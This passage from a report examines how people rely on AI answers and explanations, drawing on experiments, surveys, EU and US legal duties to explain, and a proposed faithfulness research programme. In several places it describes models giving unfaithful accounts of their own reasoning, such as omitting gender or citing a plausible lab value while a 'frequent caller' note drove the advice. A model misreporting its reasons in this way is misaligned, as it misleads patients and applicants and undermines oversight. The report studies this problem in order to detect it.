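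A control group got ordinary advice with an explanation. A second group also saw a standard reminder to verify the information, and a third saw highlighting on words that GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The fourth group got advice that argued for an answer or set out the calculation without stating the result.

The table shows how often people switched to GPT-4o's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own. The last column is the first rate divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 means people followed right and wrong advice equally often.

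| Change to the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Even after answering for themselves, people in the control group switched to wrong advice more than half the time. Highlighting and withholding the answer both significantly reduced this, but people also seemed to follow right advice less often, and neither method significantly improved the ratio. The ratio can also make a remedy look better than it is when the remedy only makes people wary. In the example of the alarming warning, the ratio would rise from 1.33 to 1.44 even though the gap stayed the same.

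Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio for the LSAT questions (p = 0.04), and it didn't do so for the jars. The LSAT result is surprising because the same reminder appeared on every answer, so it gave no hint of which ones were wrong. It could help only by prompting people to look again, and an LSAT question contains everything a careful reader needs to solve it. A p-value of 0.04, from two questions and several comparisons, is weak evidence. Bo and colleagues also expect that people may learn to ignore a constant warning.

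The clearest case of general wariness came from the jar task, where the researchers counted advice as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's own estimate. When people had to finish the calculation themselves, the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many may have skipped the calculation and kept their first guess.

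Participants' confidence did not help them recognize their mistakes either. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they made the wrong decision about whether to follow GPT-4o than after they made the right one.

### Making the answer cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether to check an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against what they would gain. If checking takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will just accept the answer. In an earlier reading comprehension study, for example, checking the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, and explanations didn't reduce over-reliance.

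The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance in harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, but made no difference in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. Larger payments for correct answers had a similar effect, which suggests that people with more at stake might check more carefully than most experiments imply.

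This is the best evidence here that an explanation can, without a forced delay, make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. But mazes suit the theory unusually well, because even when a route is hard to find, anyone can trace a proposed one and see whether it runs into a wall.

Some everyday questions have a similar structure. If a chatbot claims that a tenant must give two months' notice, it could quote the clause and its number, and the tenant could find it in the lease in less than a minute. This check would expose an invented clause, but it wouldn't show whether another clause or local law overrides a real one. For a diagnosis, there may be no step that a patient could easily check.

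### Telling people how sure the model is

A statement of confidence doesn't require the reader to check anything, so in principle it is the most suitable remedy for somebody who knows nothing about the subject. If a model marked half of its answers as 95% certain and the other half as 60% certain, and these figures were accurate, a reader who accepted only the first half would accept 61% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. No group in any of these experiments came close to that gap of 50 percentage points.

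The results so far are much less encouraging. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues showed one group the system's confidence whenever it was low, and found no significant difference between that group and people who saw only the explanation. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores made people's trust follow the system's accuracy more closely but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that had the same score.

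The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested marks words the model was unsure about writing, but a model can be unsure because several phrasings would do equally well. The highlighting can also miss an invented fact if none of its words were improbable. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, which again looks more like wariness than an ability to tell right answers from wrong.

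### Readers who cannot check anything

Most of these remedies assume the reader can help evaluate the answer. A delay helps people who can form their own opinion, and passages help people who can understand them. Easy checks help only when the answer has a part that a lay user can verify.

The closest evidence about non-experts comes from the exam experiment, where participants said before each problem whether they could solve it. When they said they couldn't, their accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with a two-sided one, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with the full trace. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for these readers, but accuracy was slightly higher with full traces, and a slightly smaller share of the answers participants accepted were wrong (43.9% against 45.9%). The researchers report no significance tests for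 this subgroup, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

If these gains are real, they are worth having, but readers would still misjudge more than four in ten answers, which is far too many for decisions about medicine or housing.

Confidence scores could help such readers more, but only if a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. According to research that Palod and colleagues cite, models asked to state their confidence are often overconfident, particularly on tasks that need specialised knowledge. Lay users most need to know when an answer may be wrong on tasks of this kind.

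## Surveys, services in use and legal duties to explain

Outside experiments, people decide every day whether to use answers they can't check. Surveys record what people say about those decisions. Services and laws determine whether anyone else checks those answers for them.

### What people say about trust

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, puts the share who were willing at 46%. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66% intentionally used AI regularly. Together, these figures imply that at least one person in five used AI regularly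 without being willing to trust it. About half said they didn't feel they understood AI, or when and how organisations used it.

The same survey found that 66% relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The New Times reports this figure alongside one for mistakes at work (56%), so it probably describes employees who use AI in their jobs, not the whole public.

American results show a similar mixture of use and distrust. In a February 2026 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about half of US adults said they used chatbots, and about a quarter said they used them every day. About four in ten said they used them to search for information, and a quarter or less for medical advice. More people expected AI to harm them and society than to benefit them. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), the survey sampled 5,119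 adults, and 59% of them distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly.

The third large source is the *Digital News Report 2026* from the Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford, which covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. About a fifth of people said they trusted answers from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted the news in general, according to Press Gazette. In the UK, only 6% trusted chatbot answers. But 44% of active users trusted AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether people who trust chatbots are more likely to use them or whether people come to trust what they use.

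### Why stated trust does not measure reliance

Surveys about trust in AI are hard to interpret partly because "AI" means different things to different people. Pew Research Center asked people to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. In response, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots and science fiction. Others named search engines, virtual assistants, or images and videos. Someone who says they distrust AI may not be thinking of ChatGPT's explanations at all. Until 2026, Pew's question about how much people had heard of AI began with a definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures, which would have steered people further from chatbots.

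Small differences in wording also affect survey results. Pew found that 13% of Americans use chatbots to get news, while the Reuters Institute found that 6% do so weekly. Both figures could be right, because someone who asks a chatbot about the news once a month would count only in Pew's.

People's reports of their own checking are also weak evidence of what they do. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many people said they verified AI answers in search, especially about health or politics, and treated them as a first pass. In the institute's 2026 survey, only 4% of active users regularly clicked through to the original sources. The two surveys asked about different services, and people can verify an answer without clicking its links. Still, the 4% figure is consistent with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which most participants never opened a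 link.

Surveys can't measure appropriate reliance, because measuring it requires knowing whether each answer was right. Two people could both say they "somewhat trust" chatbots while one accepts every wrong answer and the other accepts none. The participants who agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers came from the same country where most people told Pew they distrusted AI companies. The survey results are also about AI in general, chatbots' answers or news, so they don't show whether people think an explanation describes what produced the answer.

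The surveys are more useful for learning what people want. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% thought AI needed regulation. In *The Australian Story*, Gillespie and colleagues conclude that Australians need stronger safeguards, clearer guidance and a better understanding of AI before they fully embrace it. In the Melbourne team's previous survey, from 2023 and covering 17 countries, three in four people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if somebody monitored its accuracy, or if it had to meet a standard or satisfy an independent review board. By contrast, people told the Reuters Institute that they trusted AI answers because of their speed, their convenience and the amount of information that AI brings together, none of which is evidence that a particular answer is right.

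### Services that write for the public

Hospitals provide some of the clearest examples of model-written explanations in use. In 2025, Stanford Medicine introduced a tool that drafts a plain-language comment on a patient's test results. A doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and approves it before the patient sees it. Because the comment explains a laboratory result rather than the model's own reasoning, a qualified person can check it against a record, as with the loan letter.

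*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language and Format* (Zaretsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the errors that such a check has to catch. GPT-4 rewrote 50 hospital discharge summaries from NYU Langone Health in New York, lowering their reading level from about eleventh grade in American schools to sixth. Doctors reviewed each rewritten summary twice, and 54 of the 100 reviews gave it the top rating for accuracy. Eighteen reviews raised a safety concern, mostly about omissions, though some concerned statements the model had made up. A patient would have had no way of noticing the omissions. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may do better.

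In January 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service published the results of an early trial of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answered questions from the text of the government's own website. No official read the answers before users did. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but staff concluded that they were not accurate enough for a government site. Staff also noticed that some users dismissed the risk of error because they associated GOV.UK with reliable information, a reputation the site had earned through pages written by officials.

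AI answers in search engines reach far more people, again without anyone reading each one first. The operators could publish how often their systems are wrong, how many users complain and how many complaints they uphold, but few such figures are public. Hospital software that stores both the draft and the approved comment can show how often doctors change the text and which errors they correct. A low edit rate alone, however, might mean either that the drafts are good or that the doctors have stopped reading them.

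### Trusting what one cannot check

People trust bridges, prescription drugs and aeroplanes that they can't check themselves. They rely on a record of past performance, a professional who takes responsibility, an independent inspection or a means of redress. Each of these could support trust in a model's explanations, but the evidence that they do is uneven.

*Track record.* Chen and colleagues found that people trusted a reliable planning program much more than an unreliable language model when they learned whether each plan was correct. Most chatbot users get no such feedback. Even with feedback, one person's experience is a poor guide to rare errors. If a service is wrong 5% of the time, a user who recognises every mistake still has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing none in 20 answers. An operator that checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors can be about 95% confident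 that the error rate is below 1%. A published record of such checks could therefore be far more informative than personal experience, provided the checked answers resemble the ones the public gets. A record of correct answers does not show whether the explanations are faithful, so operators would have to test that separately.

*A responsible professional.* Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care doctors replied to simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Between 35% and 45% of them sent each faulty draft completely unedited. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful because the patients weren't real. Still, they had expertise that lay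 users lack, and they often accepted fluent drafts that contained errors. A patient who trusts a comment because a doctor approved it relies on the doctor having read it closely.

*Independent audit.* Audits can find errors that readers miss. Van Den Bulck and colleagues did something close to an audit when they compared letters with the records behind them and found reasons pointing in the wrong direction. It is less clear that news of an audit would help people rely on the right answers. The 2023 survey recorded only what people said they would do, and a certificate might lead them to accept more or fewer answers, right and wrong alike, as some of the warnings in the last section did. Who does the audit may matter too. In Pew's survey, 67% of Americans didn't trust their government to regulate AI, so federal certification might reassure few of them.

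*A way to appeal.* An appeal lets someone with access to the records examine a decision for a person who can't. The value of appeals as a source of trust in AI services is mostly an assumption so far. Appeals also depend on people suspecting that something is wrong. An applicant who reads a plausible but false reason for a refusal may accept it and not appeal, so a low number of appeals wouldn't show that a service's explanations were true.

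### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law already gives people a right to an explanation in some cases, and a dispute over a phone contract tested how much that explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, saying she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

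CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken this rule, but the court enforcing the decision didn't know what the company had to do to comply. It asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

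The judgment, as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires the company to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The CJEU suggested that a company might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

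The ruling therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and clear. A persuasive account of how credit scores usually work does not meet the "actually applied" requirement, and a printout of the SHAP values is not "intelligible". The Court did not settle how much a company may simplify, though any short letter has to leave something out.

Companies can't refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An official may see details that the applicant never does, so the procedure is a kind of audit of the individual case.

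Less than two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about it. CK's case was over a contract worth €120 a year, and the question to the CJEU alone took three years. Few people would persist that long.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right (the full text is on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page). A person affected by certain decisions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses in areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful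 to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation using the system, rather than the company that built it.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. It therefore matters most in cases the GDPR right doesn't cover, such as when an employee makes the final decision after consulting an AI system. A commentary published on AlgoSoc argues that the article may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

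It is also uncertain when the right takes effect. A 2025 consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). For Annex III systems, the Omnibus delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027. It does not amend or postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation already exists.

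But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not apply before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", and that this list is already part of the Act. Both readings seem arguable, and a court may have to choose between them.

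Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Read literally, this would let a private lender keep an unchanged scoring program for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR right would still cover the lender's fully automated decisions.

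*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation should identify the specific data used and show how the outcome came about. The explanation should also help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. BEUC asks the EU for official guidelines and wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked.

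BEUC reasons from the CJEU's principle that an explanation must let people use their other rights. This is a fair argument, but Article 86 is worded more narrowly. On one reading, an employer could explain "the role of the AI system" by truthfully stating that it ranked the candidates and a manager interviewed the top ten, without saying why it ranked anybody where it did. Guidelines would help settle whether that is enough. The complaints procedure is also incomplete. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its timeline, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for the Act.

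### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to explain credit refusals long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them on request. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires the lender to state the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

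The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to defining faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It has to disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if that reason isn't plausible to an applicant who can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

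American law requires less of lenders in other respects. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, a lender may cite "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. An applicant may therefore receive a true reason without learning what would have to change.

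In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule amending Regulation B, effective 21 July. The law firm Steptoe lists three main changes, which concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. None of them concerns the duty to give reasons for refusing credit. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, Regulation B remains the rulebook for how lenders communicate refusals.

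The CFPB stated in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew a number of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies whether or not those circulars are still in effect.

The three duties differ in scope as well as content:

| Duty | Who owes it | Which decisions | What the person can obtain |
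|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the use of the personal data | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system, including those a person makes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
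| US Regulation B | The lender | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | The specific principal reasons |

### Whether a model-written explanation would be enough

None of these laws prohibits a language model from writing the explanation, but the explanation must be accurate. If a separate scoring program made the decision, somebody can check the text against the record. The accurate loan letter described earlier would probably satisfy Regulation B, since it named income and missed payments as the main reasons. The distorted letter would fail because it omitted income, a principal reason, and falsely cited the applicant's years in the job and neighbourhood. The neighbourhood claim would also mislead a European applicant about which data the bank had used.

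A language model may not be worth using for an American notice, because a simple program can print the two or three largest negative factors from a fixed list without the risk of inventing details such as a neighbourhood. European law gives more reason to use a model, because an "intelligible" account of a procedure usually takes a few sentences.

The harder case is a decision that the language model makes itself. Suppose an employer let a model choose between two applicants for a nursing job and sent the rejected applicant the model's own explanation. The explanation might not mention gender even if gender had affected the choice, as Matton and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. It then wouldn't give the principles actually applied. The applicant probably wouldn't find out, and the employer might not know either.

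The employer could do better by testing the model than by asking it. It could change one detail of the application at a time, run each version repeatedly and report which changes altered the result. This would follow the CJEU's suggestion about variations in the data, and wouldn't depend on the model having access to its own reasons. If the model suggests changes that would have altered the result, the employer should test them before passing them on, because Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that such suggestions often fail. Even careful tests could miss an influence that nobody thought to vary, and a list of tested changes might not count as an account of the procedure and principles.

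An organisation might also argue that the model only advised and that an employee made the decision. If the employee weighed the model's arguments and checked them against the application, the employee's reasons are the reasons for the decision, and it matters less whether the model's explanation was faithful. If the employee just approved the recommendation, the employee's stated reasons are a second post-hoc explanation on top of the model's. Checking a model's output can easily turn into just approving it, as the doctors who sent faulty drafts unedited show.

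### Who answers for a false explanation

All three laws make an organisation responsible, not the model. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the score because it had calculated it, although the phone operator had refused the contract. The duty would fall on the deployer under Article 86 and on the lender under Regulation B. A company that buys its language model from Anthropic or OpenAI might try to recover its losses from the supplier by contract, but it couldn't send the applicant to the supplier for an answer.

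In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal called this, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It also held that he had no duty to check the answer against another page on the airline's website. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned false information about a fare, not a false account of a decision. But the reasoning would carry over fairly easily to a bank's letter that gave such an account.

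A company that violates people's right to information under the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for harm. The AI Act's main list of fines doesn't mention Article 86, so the penalties for violating it depend largely on each member state. The Omnibus allows fines for companies that give incorrect or misleading information to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems. The consequences are therefore clearer for misleading an official than for misleading an applicant, which is a little odd because only the official can order an inspection.

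All of these duties concern decisions that an organisation makes about a person. If a tenant asks a chatbot for advice on whether the landlord can keep the deposit, the company running the chatbot isn't deciding anything about the tenancy, so none of these three duties gives the tenant a right to learn what produced the answer. Other laws, such as those on misleading commercial practices, may apply if the answer is wrong.

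## The studies that would settle the question

None of the research described so far follows one service from the model to the person who acts on its answer. Faithfulness tests stop at the model's output, and most experiments with people use explanations that nobody has tested for faithfulness. A research programme could close this gap by studying a single use in four steps, each supplying material for the next.

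Explaining test results to patients is a good task to study, partly because hospitals already use language models to draft these explanations. Suppose a hospital's tool reads a patient's blood results and medical notes, then tells the patient either that the results can wait until the next appointment or to call the clinic this week, and gives its reasons. Doctors can judge which advice was right, and the hospital's records show what the patient did next.

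Suppose a patient has a slightly raised potassium reading, and the tool advises that the result can wait. Its advice depended on a line in her notes that describes her as a frequent caller, but the explanation it writes is that the reading is only just above the normal range.

### Study 1: the model

Study 1 would test whether the tool's explanations describe what produced its advice, using only patients' records. Researchers would draw 300 records at random from the hospital's recent cases and run the tool 30 times on each. An AI agent like the one in CHIVE would then look for causes of the advice by editing the records, so the researchers would not choose suspected causes in advance. Karvonen and colleagues designed CHIVE to work on transcripts from any source, so it should work on hospital cases.

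When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patient records. They also object to changing one concept at a time, because a model may respond to a combination of concepts. A doctor should therefore check the edited records, and the researchers should add pairs of real patients who differ in only one or two details.

The main measure would be NSG, the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanation delivers. Another set of predictions would use an explanation from a different model that gave the same advice. Such comparisons are easy to neglect. Karvonen and colleagues complain that most of Anthropic's published case studies lack a baseline without the interpretability tools, so nobody can tell how much the tools added to what a reader already knew from the transcript.

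Researchers would also count misleading cases. They might call a case misleading if an edit changes how often the tool gives certain advice by at least 50 percentage points and the explanation gave no reason to expect that. Suppose the tool writes "can wait" for the potassium patient in 27 of 30 runs, but in only 6 of 30 after researchers delete the words "frequent caller". The case would be misleading if the explanation cited only the potassium reading.

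Even a perfect result would leave some doubt. If the true rate of misleading cases is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result one time in 20 is the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if 300 trials produce no misleading case, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that sends 100,000 explanations a year might mislead 1,000 patients. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials with no misleading case. A single misleading case in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

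The rule applies only to independent trials, so 30 runs on one record count as one trial. It also assumes that the test catches every misleading case. If the agent's edits expose only half of them, finding none in 300 trials is compatible with a rate of about 2%.

The hospital should decide before the study what rate of misleading cases it will tolerate. If it wants 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, one misleading case in 300 is enough for the tool to fail. The tool would also fail if its explanations predicted its advice no better than borrowed ones did. In that case, its explanations might still be useful medical information, but the hospital shouldn't present them as the tool's reasons.

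### Study 2: understanding

Study 2 repeats the prediction test with lay people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best template. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI system had supposedly sorted into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay marked the stretch that had decided the answer, but for some participants the researchers moved it partly off that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, everyone predicted 20 more classifications without it.

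People predicted 69.0% of the classifications correctly when the overlay was fully accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 62.5% when the overlay covered 85% of the right stretch, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. More faithful explanations therefore helped people predict better, but the benefit had almost disappeared at 70%. Even with perfect explanations, some people did very well and others scored close to chance.

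All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so a study of test results should recruit equal numbers of people with low and adequate health literacy, measured by a short test, and record their medical knowledge separately. Each person would read the tool's advice with no explanation, with the tool's explanation or with one written by a doctor who had seen the results of Study 1. They would then predict the tool's advice for slightly different patients. If readers did well with the doctor's text and badly with the tool's, the tool's text would be at fault. If they did badly with both, the reasons may be too hard to convey in a short message.

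Researchers should also ask participants what they think the advice depended on. Of the 51 people who saw fully accurate overlays, only 14 described the right pattern, and some people in the study predicted well while describing the wrong one. Ratings of how helpful an explanation seemed could not replace this question, because they correlated with people's accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

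Medical research relies heavily on such ratings. The review *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* covers 38 studies with only 387 lay participants, and its main outcomes are rating scales and readability scores. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, compares ordinary eye-care notes with notes that include an AI summary checked by an ophthalmologist. The trial is due to enrol 460 people, according to the trial directory DecenTrialz, and its main outcome is a comprehension score on a five-point scale (Syfrah, 2025).

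The largest study of this kind found that summaries of lung scans most helped people with lower English and health literacy. Sohn Lab's *Advancing Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting with LLMs* lists 1,815 participants. But the participants rated their own comprehension, and *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* reports that they were online volunteers reading about imagined results. Study 2 would show whether the people who feel most helped also learn the most. Patients can also understand a summary that is wrong. The ASCO Post reports that researchers found clinically relevant errors in a trial of simplified CT reports for cancer patients.

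Study 2 could define failure using a margin of 10 percentage points, or two predictions in 20, borrowed from Baer and colleagues. If the confidence interval for the gain over no explanation lies wholly below 10 points, the explanation has failed to inform people usefully. If the interval includes both zero and 10 points, the study is inconclusive. Baer and colleagues got an inconclusive result when they compared 85% with 100% accuracy, partly because they had planned for less variation in people's scores.

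The number of people needed in each group is roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the difference to detect. Baer and colleagues found a standard deviation of 23.7 points for accurate explanations, so detecting a 10-point gain takes about 90 people per group. Three kinds of explanation and two levels of literacy make six groups, or about 540 people.

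### Study 3: reliance

Somebody who can predict the tool may still follow its mistakes. Study 3 asks whether people accept fewer wrong answers when they see the tool's real reasons. It crosses two factors, whether the advice is right and whether the explanation is faithful:

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | How often people accept sound advice when they see the real reasons | Whether false reasons persuade people just as well |
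| Wrong advice | Whether the real reasons expose the mistake | How often false reasons hide the mistake |

If the potassium patient should have called the clinic, her case belongs in the bottom row. A faithful explanation would mention that her notes call her a frequent caller, and she might well object. An unfaithful one would mention only her potassium reading, which sounds reasonable. The difference in acceptance between the two cells in that row shows how much faithful explanations protect people from bad advice. The top row is needed because real reasons might also put people off good advice. If faithful explanations reduce acceptance equally in both rows, they have only made people warier.

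The explanations would come from Study 1. The tool's reasons will probably vary over 30 runs, so for some records the researchers could find two explanations with the same advice, one that mentions the real cause and one that omits it. Each participant should see only one kind, because Sharma and colleagues found that people noticed false explanations only when they could compare them with other ones.

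The faithful and unfaithful explanations should match in length, tone and reading level. If faithful explanations help, it is most likely because the real reason for a mistake often looks bad. Matching on plausibility as well would isolate faithfulness from everything else, but it would remove this effect. It would be better to have other people rate plausibility separately, then check how much of the difference in acceptance their ratings explain.

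Most studies vary either the advice or the explanation's presence or style, because researchers can easily tell when a language model's answer is wrong but have no reference for checking its reasons. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, reports a preregistered experiment that tested adding explanations to AI advice and showing separate advice for each type of input. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with neither addition to 66.9% with both. How often people followed the AI varied by condition, but they didn't get better at telling correct advice from flawed advice. The experiment can't show whether more faithful explanations would have helped.

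The study closest to the crossed design is *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the advice was right, Kayser and colleagues called explanations with high ratings "convincing" and those with low ratings "confusing". When the advice was wrong, they called explanations with high ratings "revealing" and those with low ratings "misleading".

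Kayser and colleagues found that participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong AI advice when it came with a comparatively accurate written explanation than when it came with none. True statements can therefore make a false conclusion more convincing. But the participants had medical training, and Kayser and colleagues stress that factual correctness is different from faithfulness. In Study 3, every medical fact should be true in all four conditions, so that only the reasons for the advice differ.

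The study must also be large enough. For two false acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the number of judgements needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, the rates were 53.4% for the answer alone and 46.9% for two-sided explanations. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 924 judgements of wrong answers per group (7.84 × 0.4979/0.004225).

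If each person judges four wrong answers, each group would need 231 people if all the judgements were independent. But one person's judgements resemble each other, so four from the same person provide less information than four from different people. The usual correction is to multiply the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. Assuming a correlation of 0.1, which a pilot study should check, the multiplier is 1.3 and each group needs about 300 people.

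Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group, which by the same arithmetic gave them roughly a one-in-eight chance of detecting this difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. Testing whether faithfulness widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones by 6.5 points would take around 400 people per group, because the uncertainty in the acceptance rate for right answers is also included.

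These figures allow for differences between people but not between questions. If everyone judged the same four mistakes, the result might depend on those four. The researchers should spread a large set of cases across participants and estimate the final numbers by simulating from pilot data, as Kayser and colleagues did.

Half the advice in this design would be wrong, which is unrealistic but efficient. Palod and colleagues defend the same choice, arguing that false trust rarely shows up when a model is almost always right. But people may be less alert when mistakes are rare, so a second version should make only one answer in 20 wrong. That version would need about 924 people per group if each person judged 20 answers.

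Faithful explanations would fail the test if the study showed that they lower acceptance of wrong advice by no more than five points, or that they lower acceptance of right advice by just as much. The hospital could still publish the tool's real reasons for auditors, but it couldn't claim that they protect patients.

### Study 4: the service in use

Study 4 would test whether the explanations improve patients' decisions over several months. A hospital group could use a staggered rollout, known as a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose 12 clinics start by sending the tool's advice without reasons. Every two months, three clinics chosen at random begin to add explanations, until all 12 have them. At each stage, the researchers compare clinics that have explanations with those still waiting. If they simply compared results before and after, they might attribute changes to the explanations that would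 have happened anyway, for example because patients were getting used to AI.

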